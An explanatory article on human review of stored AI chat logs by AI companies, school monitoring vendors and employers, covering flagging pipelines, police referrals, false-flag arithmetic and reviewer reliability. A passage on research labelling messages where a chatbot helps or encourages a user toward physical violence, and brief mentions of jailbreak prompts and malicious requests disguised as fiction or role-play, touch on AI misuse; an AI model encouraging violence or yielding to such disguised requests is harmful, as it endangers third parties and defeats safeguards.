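# Human review of AI chat logs: what it detects and how it changes users' behaviour

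## What log review is and how a conversation reaches a human reviewer

In log review, people read stored AI conversations, usually after software has selected them. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT keep a log of what each user typed and what the system answered, and whoever holds the log can read it later. AI companies look for users who plan violence or break the company's rules. Schools look for students in distress or danger, and employers look for staff who misuse an AI tool, for instance by pasting confidential files into it. Depending on the setting, the reviewer can warn the user, close an account, call a parent, start disciplinary proceedings or inform the police.

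Some safeguards act earlier, during the conversation. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to decline requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still answering factual or historical questions without the operational detail. Developers and schools also use real-time blocking, in which separate software stops a prompt, an answer or a web page before it gets through. American schools have long used web filters, which the Children's Internet Protection Act mandates. A newer measure will let ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

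Log review deals with a user, often based on what they wrote over days or weeks, while a refusal or block deals with a single message and needs no human reader. By the time someone reads the conversation, the user already has the model's answer. The same request can lead to both a refusal and a review, because software can select a conversation for reading even if the model refused to help.

### Who reviews whom

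Log review takes place in three settings, and the reviewer's relation to the user is different in each.

Reviewers at an AI company are strangers to the user. They check conversations against the company's usage policies. OpenAI's prohibitions include threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get round the safeguards. Reviewers can ordinarily cut off a user's access, but they cannot expel or dismiss the user as a school or employer could. The company involves anyone else only in the most serious cases.

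In a school, the reviewer may be a teacher, an administrator or a moderator at an outside firm, and the school knows who the student is. Schools buy monitoring mostly to prevent suicide, violence and cyberbullying. A worrying message can lead to a talk with a counsellor, a call home, a punishment or a visit from a police officer.

An employer's reviewers usually work in compliance, legal or security departments. They look for leaks of sensitive data, inappropriate messages and breaches of the rules that apply to regulated businesses such as banks. They can also identify who wrote each prompt, and even when they send an employee a polite notice, the employer still has its ordinary power to discipline that employee.

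Some users can also leave a monitored service more easily than others. An adult who dislikes OpenAI's reviewers can use another chatbot, but a student whose only computer is a school laptop has less choice. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) concludes that these students, who often come from poorer families, are probably monitored more heavily than classmates who own a device.

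### Inside an AI company

AI companies can't have people read everything their users write, so software has to screen it first. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

The software flags conversations that may be harmful or against the rules. OpenAI lists several tools that check what users write and how they behave. Classifiers are models that sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless. Reasoning models are language models that work through a question in steps before they answer, which makes them better suited to ambiguous passages. Hash matching turns a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files. Blocklists are fixed lists of forbidden items. Hash matching and blocklists can find only what somebody has already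 listed, while classifiers and reasoning models can also flag new sentences, though they sometimes misjudge them.

Four quantities describe how well this selection works. The base rate is the share of all conversations that actually involve misuse or show danger. Sensitivity is the share of those real cases that the software flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases. When the base rate is very low, even accurate software can produce mostly false flags. OpenAI's description of its process includes no figures for any of these quantities.

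A trained employee or contractor then reads the flagged material in context, which can include the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Context matters because a novelist, a frightened neighbour and a would-be attacker can type much the same sentence. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer study. If the breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account at once, and may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reconsiders the decision.

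Escalation means passing a reviewed case to someone who can act on it, such as a senior investigator, a parent, a school counsellor or the police. OpenAI investigates a small share of cases more deeply. Staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, but they may receive a notice when software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Constantin reports that, since July 2026, parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

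The threshold for calling the police has changed. In 2025, Noor Al-Sibai pointed out in Futurism a passage deep in an OpenAI blog post which said that a "small team" read conversations about harming others and "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. The 2026 description omits "may". It also calls the referral criteria flexible, because a user can be dangerous without ever spelling out the target, means and timing of an attack. Reviewers can therefore act on an incomplete plan, and more depends on their judgement.

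Huxiu's Chinese article *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), roughly "the first person locked up because an AI called the police", describes an American case that went through every stage. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described where he would wait for her. Software flagged the chats, OpenAI's reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the FBI, so the article's title overstates the AI's role. The FBI passed the chats to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives then compared them with text messages the man had sent to the woman herself. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor.

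Such referrals are no longer rare. OpenAI made more than 200 to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin, and plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The reported figure does not include how many conversations software flagged or people read before those referrals were made. Reports about child exploitation are handled separately and are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two voluntary police referrals within six weeks by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and finds no published threshold for either.

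The number of reviewers limits how many conversations can be read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it receives. If the queue grows faster than the team, reviewers may reach a correctly flagged conversation too late to help anyone. Making the flagging more sensitive lengthens the queue.

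Police can also request a user's conversations when nothing has been flagged. OpenAI's policy is to hand over user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests. The authorities usually have a suspect already when they make such requests, whereas log review can identify a suspect the police had never heard of.

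### In schools: outside vendors and classroom tools

Many schools review AI conversations by hiring an outside company to scan what students do on school accounts and devices, including their chatbot conversations. Others use a classroom AI product that lets teachers read students' chat histories.

The school or district buys the vendor's service and connects it to students' accounts, laptops or browsers. Software then scans the activity continuously and, when something looks wrong, alerts school administrators with the student's name and the offending text. Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now* describes one more step, in which a moderator at the vendor first decides whether the software made a mistake. The excerpt then goes to a school official, who might show it to a police officer.

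Chatbots have become a selling point for these firms. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) quotes vendors' warnings to educators before the new school year, including one that the risks of students using AI "can literally be deadly". A GoGuardian employee cited by Gizmodo said that AI chats came up in about every customer meeting. Another vendor, Lightspeed Systems, reported that 45.9% of the problematic conversations it found took place on the companion service Character.ai, 37% on ChatGPT and 17.2% elsewhere. A school cannot conclude from these shares that one chatbot is more dangerous than another without knowing how much students used each service.

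The fullest survey of the vendors is the one by O'Daffer and colleagues. They searched a database of government purchasing records and an index of educational technology, found 169 candidate companies, and kept the 14 that monitored students' messages, social media or browsing and tied alerts to individual students. Between February and June 2024 they saved the content of the companies' websites. Two coders then labelled each site independently, using 40 codes, and settled every disagreement by discussion. The main counts were these:

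| What the company reports on its website | Companies, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitors school-issued devices | 13 |
| Monitors around the clock, wherever the student is | 12 |
| Uses AI to flag activity | 10 |
| Sends alerts to school staff after hours | 10 |
| Has a human team that reviews alerts | 6 |
| Monitors at least some activity on personal accounts | 6 |
| Monitors at least some activity on students' own computers or phones | 5 |
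| Gives individual students a "risk" or "wellness" score | 4 |
| May contact the police itself | 2 |

By these figures, only a minority of vendors use a human moderator like the one in Gizmodo's account. The other companies say that the first person to read an alert is a member of the school's staff, who may receive it at eleven at night. The four companies not counted as using AI also automate their alerts but do not explain how.

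All of this rests on what the companies say about themselves. Their websites are marketing, so they may advertise a feature that few schools switch on or omit something that happens every day, and one of the 14 companies published almost nothing and declined to answer questions. The count of human review teams is therefore open to doubt. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle, one of the best-known vendors, among the companies without such a team, but the newsletter writer Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, describes hourly-paid moderators at Gaggle who read student messages day and night. The newsletter is weaker evidence than a coded survey, but the survey's coders could only record teams that the websites mentioned. Six is best taken as the number of companies that advertised human review in 2024. The survey also had no category for chatbot conversations, which the vendors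 have since made prominent in their marketing.

With classroom tools, teachers can read students' chat logs without going through an outside company. According to *AI Companion*, Kira Learning's help page for a chatbot that accompanies students through their lessons, teachers can view the logs of any student they suspect of wasting time. Software also sends the class teacher a notification, with the student's name and the words used, if a student writes about being hurt or about a plan to hurt someone. Some products of this kind let teachers mark a notification as right or wrong and report messages that the software missed.

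A teacher with an open log can read it without waiting for a flag, unlike the vendors' moderators and OpenAI reviewers in the processes described above. The teacher may therefore notice what software overlooks, but can also see every harmless question asked by a student they will grade. Teachers have less choice about escalating a concern, because many American states make them mandated reporters, whom the law obliges to report suspected abuse. Kira Learning reminds teachers that a flag can trigger that duty. Its help page describes no appeal, and neither does O'Daffer and colleagues' outline of the vendor process, so a student who thinks a joke was wrongly flagged has to take it up with the school.

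In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs what schools may do with the logs. It protects education records, which are records that a school, or a party acting for it, keeps and that directly relate to a student. It allows schools to share identifiable student information with contractors who do work that school staff would otherwise do, which is how vendors come to hold the data.

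### At work

Workplace AI products produce an audit log, which shows that a conversation took place, and a content export, which shows what the employee and the AI system wrote. How much a reviewer can learn depends on which of these records they see.

The audit log for Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, starts automatically in any organisation that has auditing switched on. According to Microsoft, it records the user, the time, the application, the files Copilot opened to prepare its answer, an identifier for each message, and a marker for attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The default retention period is 180 days. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the log includes the text of conversations. Its training material describes logs that include "prompts submitted to Copilot", while its guide to the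 limits of auditing states that the log does not record the text of prompts or responses, and refers investigators to eDiscovery tools, which legal departments use to collect documents for a case. The list of fields supports the guide, since it includes message identifiers but no text.

To read the text of conversations, an employer needs an additional product. Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps* explains how it works. An administrator writes a policy that names the employees it covers, the people who will review them and the conditions that trigger a match. When a prompt or response matches, it appears in a queue with the full text and the employee's name. The reviewer can tag it as compliant, noncompliant or questionable, notify the employee, escalate it, mark it as misclassified, or open a legal case. An employer can also leave the conditions blank and set the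 share of messages for review to 100%, which sends every AI conversation to the queue. Microsoft suggests this as a way to learn how staff use AI, but warns that it may produce a large number of messages in a large organisation. The guide doesn't describe any way for employees to appeal.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell business customers similar access to their employees' chats. Anthropic's audit logs leave out chat titles and content, but the customer's "Primary Owner", the most senior account holder, can export these separately. For continuous monitoring, a programming interface feeds chats and files into the employer's own security software. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* specifies that only the Primary Owner of a Claude Enterprise organisation can turn the interface on, and that ordinary administrators cannot see the settings page. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools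 for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced a comparable service that covers time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and "memories", the facts about a user that ChatGPT carries from one chat to the next. Since December 2025 OpenAI has supplied the data within minutes, as log files that nobody can alter afterwards, so an employer that reads them as they arrive can review chats in close to real time.

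Employees may not notice that their AI use is logged. A Microsoft deployment guide rates the impact of audit logging on users as low because it "operates transparently", which in computing means that users don't see it. Microsoft's *Deploy Collection Policies for AI Interaction Locations* rates the impact of policies that capture the text of conversations as medium, and says they may affect employees' expectations of privacy.

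Log review also misses some conversations. Microsoft's tools can cover outside chatbots that staff open in a browser, but only if the employer pays extra and manages the browser. They do not cover a personal phone on a mobile network. Unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, is the use of AI tools that a school or employer has not sanctioned and cannot see. Restricting a tool changes which use falls into this category. Common Sense Privacy's *Why Denver Public Schools Restricted ChatGPT and Scaled Up MagicSchool*, a promotional case study, describes how the Denver district narrowed teachers' access to ChatGPT in early 2026, partly over concerns about oversight, and made MagicSchool its only approved AI tool for students. Denver students can still use ChatGPT at home on a device the district does not manage.

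### What review can do to behaviour

Review can catch misuse, as it did in the Florida case, and everything in the pipelines described above serves that purpose. Its other effects depend on what users believe about the reviewers, whether or not anyone reads the chats.

Deterrence occurs when people refrain from misuse because they expect to be caught. It requires users to know about the review, so an employer whose logging nobody notices can catch rule-breakers but can hardly deter them. Displacement occurs when misuse continues on a tool, account or device that nobody reviews. An employee who has learned that the company reads Copilot prompts may paste the same confidential file into a private chatbot account, where the employer can no longer detect the leak. A chilling effect occurs when people give up legitimate activity because they believe someone is watching. A student might decide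 not to ask a chatbot about depression, or about being gay, because the question could reach a teacher. Huxiu raises the same concern about the Florida case, that people who need help may start to censor themselves and the danger they pose then stays hidden.

An organisation that reviews chat logs will find it hard to tell these effects apart. Caught misuse produces a flag and a case file, but deterrence, displacement and chilling all show up in the log as fewer flags. If a school announces that it reads AI chats and its alerts then fall by half, some students may have stopped misusing the chatbot, some may have moved to their phones, and some may have stopped asking for help. To find out which of these happened, someone has to look beyond the log, at what students do on unmonitored devices and what questions they no longer ask.

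## Why most flags are false when misuse is rare

Screening software can judge 99% of conversations correctly and still fill the reviewers' queue almost entirely with harmless ones. Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are dangerous conversations. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software performs.

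### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate p, the software's sensitivity s and its false-positive rate f. Real cases make up a share p of all conversations and the software flags a share s of them, so correct flags amount to ps. Harmless conversations make up the remaining 1 − p. The software flags a share f of those, which adds (1 − p)f false flags. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

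precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In an example with invented figures, a company screens one million conversations, of which 100 are real cases, so p is 0.0001. Its software has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. It flags 90 of the 100 real cases, but also 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

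In a test where half the conversations were dangerous, 99% of the same software's flags would be correct. A school or employer that sees only the test result could greatly underestimate the share of false flags it will receive.

A base rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The base rate depends on whether messages or users are counted, and it is higher for users. Of those active in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The post gives no estimate for planned violence against others. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations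 means accepting some false flags, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of screening. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates AI tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 flags from one of the tools, GPT-5.1, are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. When that share is 0.1%, even a 0.1% false-positive rate makes about half of all detections wrong.

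### What human reviewers add, and the hours they need

Suppose human reviewers then read all 10,089 flagged conversations. They confirm 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones, which leaves 72 real cases and about 500 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 13%. Overall sensitivity falls to 72%, because the software missed ten of the 100 real cases and the reviewers dismissed another 18.

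If each flag takes three minutes to read, reviewers need about 500 hours, or a week's work for 13 people. The table shows how the result changes with a different threshold (how suspicious a conversation must look before the software flags it) and with a higher base rate (how common misuse is). The reviewers' error rates stay the same throughout, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Scenario, per million conversations | Flags | Reading hours | Real cases confirmed | Harmless ones confirmed | Final precision | Overall sensitivity |
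|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,089 | 504 | 72 | 500 | 13% | 72% |
| Looser threshold (s = 0.97, f = 0.03) | 30,094 | 1,505 | 78 | 1,500 | 5% | 78% |
| Stricter threshold (s = 0.6, f = 0.001) | 1,060 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 49% | 48% |
| Base rate ten times higher | 10,890 | 545 | 720 | 500 | 59% | 72% |

Loosening the threshold finds about six more real cases, but it takes 1,000 extra hours and reviewers wrongly confirm 1,000 more harmless conversations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a confirmation leads to. Many more mistakes are acceptable if a school counsellor asks a student how they are than if a company calls the police.

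The higher base rate raises precision from 13% to 59%, even though the software and the reviewers are no better. An organisation can use this effect by screening only a group in which danger is more common, such as accounts with earlier violations, but it will then miss first-time cases outside that group.

The workload also limits which thresholds a large company can choose. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had one conversation a week, the original example would require more than 11,000 full-time readers. OpenAI's review team is small, so the company must flag a far smaller share of conversations than the example assumes, filter the flags again before people see them, or leave many flagged conversations unread. Social networks save time by grouping near-identical posts, a technique that *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes, but private conversations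 are less likely to be near-identical.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. They may not be, because the harmless conversations in the queue are the ones that look most like threats, and wording that triggered a false flag can also mislead a reviewer. At Pinterest, experts who check false positives typically find borderline material, according to Dobi and colleagues. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of the flagged harmless conversations instead of 5%, final precision in the original example would fall from 13% to about 3.5%.

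White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people judge cases that software has selected for their difficulty. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photos for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's, and participants decided whether any of the eight was the applicant. The 36 students in the first experiment were wrong in more than half of the trials with adult faces. In an earlier experiment with ordinary line-ups, people were wrong 30% of the time. Those photos were taken only minutes apart, while the passport photos were often taken many years apart, so the software's selection may explain only part of the difference. Passport officers who used the software at work did no better than untrained participants. A small group of specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better, which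 suggests that selecting and training examiners helps more than routine practice.

### How reliable the reviewers are

The reviewers' error rates in the example are invented too. Research on moderators, radiologists and other people who check material for a living gives some idea of what real rates might be, although most of it concerns posts or images rather than chat logs.

Reviewers often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to label prompts that were hard for software to classify. More than one person labelled 225 of the prompts, with a moderate kappa of 0.55 for the choice between safe and harmful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.50 for sorting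 material into hateful, offensive and neutral.

Percentage agreement can be misleading for rare categories. In the hate speech study, annotators agreed more than 97% of the time on whether something was a scam, yet the average kappa across languages, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. Two reviewers who each flagged 2% of items at random would agree about 96% of the time, because both would nearly always say no. A company that advertises 97% agreement may therefore have reviewers who seldom agree on which items to flag.

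Whole conversations are hard to label consistently, even when the question sounds easy. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two authors read 300 real chatbot conversations and judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. Many of the disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as one where the user only wrote "Hi". Clearer instructions could have settled those, but an organisation will not discover gaps in its instructions if only one person reads each case. *Venire* (2024), which describes a panel-review system for Reddit moderators, notes that moderation logs mostly record one decision per comment.

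Reviewers may also defer to the software, which is known as automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI assistance. Where the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers' "certainly absent" ratings fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flag they doubted because of possible legal consequences. Someone reviewing a violent chat may feel the same pressure, since dismissing it could look negligent if the user later hurts somebody.

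In another experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%.

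Log reviewers who see mostly false flags have less reason to trust them. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, found little sign of blind deference among video moderators at Google, who saw software hints about which parts of a video might break the rules. The designers tuned the software so that at least 40% of hints would be correct. Moderators accepted 35%, though the similar percentages don't prove that they accepted the right ones. More than half of the violations they marked lay outside the hints.

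A queue of mostly false flags creates the opposite risk, that reviewers get used to dismissing them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The reviewers' queue in the example above is close to the 1% condition.

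*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was there, though their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker than the average. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but a log reviewer seldom learns what a dismissed user went on to do. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead stretch a category as it becomes rarer, so a reviewer who sees few real threats might start to treat milder remarks as threats.

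Fatigue and boredom probably make the problem worse. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people who compare faces with photos get considerably worse at noticing mismatches over one long session, and also under time pressure. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and neither adding a second reader nor making people slow down helped. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that worked was short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

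### Why a conversation is hard to judge

Fiction, jokes, research and anger can all read like a threat. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), readers labelled messages in which a chatbot helps or encourages a user to commit physical violence. They had to exclude video games, fiction, role-play, metaphors and quarrels with no mention of physical harm. They also had to distinguish a poem the chatbot wrote to the user from one it drafted for the user to send to someone else.

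Reviewers can't dismiss everything that looks like fiction, either. Ferrao and colleagues note that people hide malicious requests inside stories, role-play and educational questions, while harmless prompts can contain alarming words. The reviewer has to infer what the user wants, and often can't ask.

A single message may not contain enough information to show whether a flag is correct. A question about a building's opening hours is more worrying if the same user asked about ammunition last week and drafted a farewell letter yesterday. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Reading more of the history can also clear a user, for instance when earlier chats show that an apparent threat is part of a novel. But at ten minutes a flag instead of three, reviewing the flags in the original example would take about 1,700 hours, and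 reviewers would see much more of each person's private life.

### How to estimate the missed cases

To judge a real system, an outsider would need to know the number of conversations the software screened, the number it flagged, the number reviewers read, and the number they confirmed as misuse. The outsider would also need the base rate of misuse, the sensitivity and false-positive rate of both the software and the reviewers, and some check on whether the confirmed cases were real.

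Interpreting these figures requires a definition of a real case, and companies' public policies are vague about it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compares the policies of major American AI companies. OpenAI's standard for calling the police is an "imminent and credible" risk, but the company does not say what facts would establish one. Anthropic and Microsoft state only how strongly they must believe that disclosure is warranted. Meta, xAI and Google say that people may view conversations, but do not connect this to referral decisions.

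Counts of alerts or police referrals, such as those that school vendors and OpenAI publish, don't show what share of misuse reviewers detect. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that social media companies' takedown figures can rise because of more hate speech, more thorough moderation or a change in the rules. Sensitivity is the number of violations that moderators acted on divided by the total number of violations, so calculating it requires an estimate of how common violations are.

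Flagged cases alone cannot provide that estimate. When reviewers confirm 72 real cases, overall sensitivity is 72% if there were 100 in total, but about 7% if there were 1,000. The case files would look the same either way. The missed share can be large. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), an audit of Reddit comments, estimates that moderators removed only about 5% of comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016–17, and about 11% in late 2020. Many of these violations were minor, and moderators may catch a larger share of serious threats. Outside researchers could do this audit because Reddit comments are public, but usually only the organisation that holds a chat log can examine it.

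Testers can estimate sensitivity by writing conversations that ought to be caught, entering them through ordinary-looking accounts, and counting how many the software flags and the reviewers confirm. If the software catches 90 of 100, its sensitivity for conversations like these is probably between 83% and 94%. The result depends on how closely the tests resemble real cases, and testers may write clearer threats than a cautious attacker would. Reviewers should not know which cases are tests, and the tests should be infrequent, because extra targets can make people more alert than usual. This method does not measure the base rate.

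A random sample of unflagged logs avoids the problem of artificial cases, but it needs to be very large. In the original example, ten real cases remain among 989,911 unflagged conversations. Reading 10,000 of these at random would take another 500 hours, with only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a real case. If reviewers found none, up to about 300 missed cases would still be plausible, so the software's sensitivity could be anywhere above roughly 23%.

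Pinterest's method makes better use of the reading time. Dobi and colleagues explain that software gives each item a risk score, and riskier items are more likely to be sampled. Each sampled item is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the method were applied to chat logs, a conversation with a one-in-ten chance would count as ten, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance would count as a thousand. Every conversation must keep some chance of selection, or the sample would miss the same misuse that the software misses.

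Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample and checks it against the majority vote of three human labels. The labels still contain errors, but a correction is possible if the labeller's own error rates are known:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s and f are the labeller's sensitivity and false-positive rate. If the labeller flags 0.19% of cases, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.001, the true rate is about 0.1%. At the base rate of 0.01% in the chat example, the same labeller would flag about 0.11% of cases, nearly all of them wrongly, and a slight error in the estimate of f would outweigh the real cases. Weighted sampling also works poorly for dangerous conversations that the software rates as harmless. They rarely enter the sample, and each one that does carries so much weight that it can change the whole estimate.

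## What student monitoring has caught, missed and wrongly flagged

Securly, which sells web filters and monitoring software to schools, has published figures on more than two million conversations between students and chatbots. In November 2025 it launched a dashboard that shows district administrators how students use AI on school-issued devices. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers December to 20 February, and its *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026) extends the period to 17 April. If a prompt's topic breaks the district's rules, the software deflects it by blocking it or steering the student elsewhere. It flags prompts that may involve self-harm, bullying or violence.

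| | To 20 February 2026 | To 17 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Districts | 1,312 | 1,454 |
| Students | 116,950 | 193,603 |
| Conversations | 1,196,304 | 2,252,476 |
| Conversations with at least one deflection | 241,519 (20%) | 486,744 (22%) |
| Share of those that were attempts to get schoolwork done | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| Prompts flagged for safety | 24,174 | 47,429 |

Nearly all the deflections concerned schoolwork. In the longer period, the software deflected about 20% of all conversations because of schoolwork and 1.6% for other reasons, and more than half of that 1.6% involved games. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) opens by reporting that roughly one in five interactions involved cheating, self-harm, bullying and other problem behaviour, which makes the chats sound more alarming than they were.

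Securly says about 2% of prompts were flagged for safety, but it appears to have divided the number of flagged prompts by the number of conversations. Many conversations contain several prompts, so the share of prompts is probably lower. But safety flags come only from districts that use another Securly product, Aware, while the conversations come from every district in the analysis, so the rate in districts that use Aware may be higher.

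Neither analysis reports how many flags a person confirmed, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many students are in danger. If one conversation in 500 involved real danger, at most one in ten flagged conversations would be a real case, even if the software caught every one.

Securly flagged 0.4% of students' web searches, a fifth of its rate for AI chats. Its chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Klein that it was too early to explain the gap. She said the company had refined its search monitoring for years, while its work on AI chats was brand new. Students may confide more in a chatbot than in a search engine, or the newer software may make more mistakes.

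ChatGPT accounted for 37% of the conversations in the longer period but 76% of the safety flags. Securly's own chatbot accounted for 19% of conversations and under 2% of flags. Securly has a commercial interest in that contrast. The difference may arise because students use Securly's chatbot more for class exercises and ChatGPT more for private questions.

Some flags were correct. One student asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Another searched for the nerves in the forearm and wrist, then switched to an AI tool and asked how to commit suicide. Klein reports that in both cases Securly identified the student, whose name is normally hidden in the data, and district officials learned of the danger.

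Other vendors publish less. Lightspeed Systems' *AI Is Here. But Is AI Safe for Students?*, a sales page, reports more than 10,000 incidents in a year on AI sites across more than 130 web domains, although it says 85% of schools block most generative AI for most students. It does not give the number of conversations scanned or of incidents that turned out to be real. Securly flagged more than four times that number of prompts in under five months, but a flagged prompt and an "incident" may not be equivalent, and Lightspeed's customers mostly block these tools.

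A product sheet from GoGuardian, which sells the monitoring tool Beacon, lists more than 122,000 "active planning" alerts in 2025 from students' online activity in general. More than 7,000 of these were "escalated". If that means a person confirmed the danger, the figures suggest that about 6% of alerts were serious, but it could also mean that a school had not answered the first notification.

### Cheating and danger are different things to detect

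Securly's two counts cover different problems in the same chats. A study from Singapore shows why software built to find dangerous conversations may overlook poor use of AI for learning. Yeo's *LLM Safety in an Educational Context* used logs from five weeks of real lessons in which students used a chatbot on the national online learning platform. The team selected 120 conversations, favouring ambiguous ones, and asked 12 educators whether each conversation needed a teacher to step in and which kinds of risk it showed. The team then interviewed each educator for an hour about their reasoning.

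The educators found behaviour that common AI safety criteria do not cover. Students told the chatbot to do the task for them, sent it meaningless or unrelated messages, or refused to engage with the exercise. Many insulted or tried to intimidate it. Some described distressing events that fell short of self-harm but still needed attention from a teacher or counsellor. The educators had to distinguish these from stories that students invented to make mischief. The team added categories for cognitive shortcuts, distraction, student distress and emotional overreliance.

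The study reports no error rates, and its sample can't show how common these findings are because the team chose the conversations for their difficulty. The team has since built a preliminary system that uses a language model to find risky messages, and is piloting it.

Misuse for schoolwork is probably common, so most flags for it may be correct even if the software is fairly inaccurate. Deciding what counts as misuse is harder. Securly's example of a deflected prompt is a multiple-choice question about the principles of Puritanism. A student who pastes it into a chatbot may be cheating on a quiz or checking an answer while revising, and the teacher who set the work is best placed to know which. Danger is much rarer and has less to do with the assignment. Judging it requires knowing the student, and a counsellor may be better placed to do that than the subject teacher.

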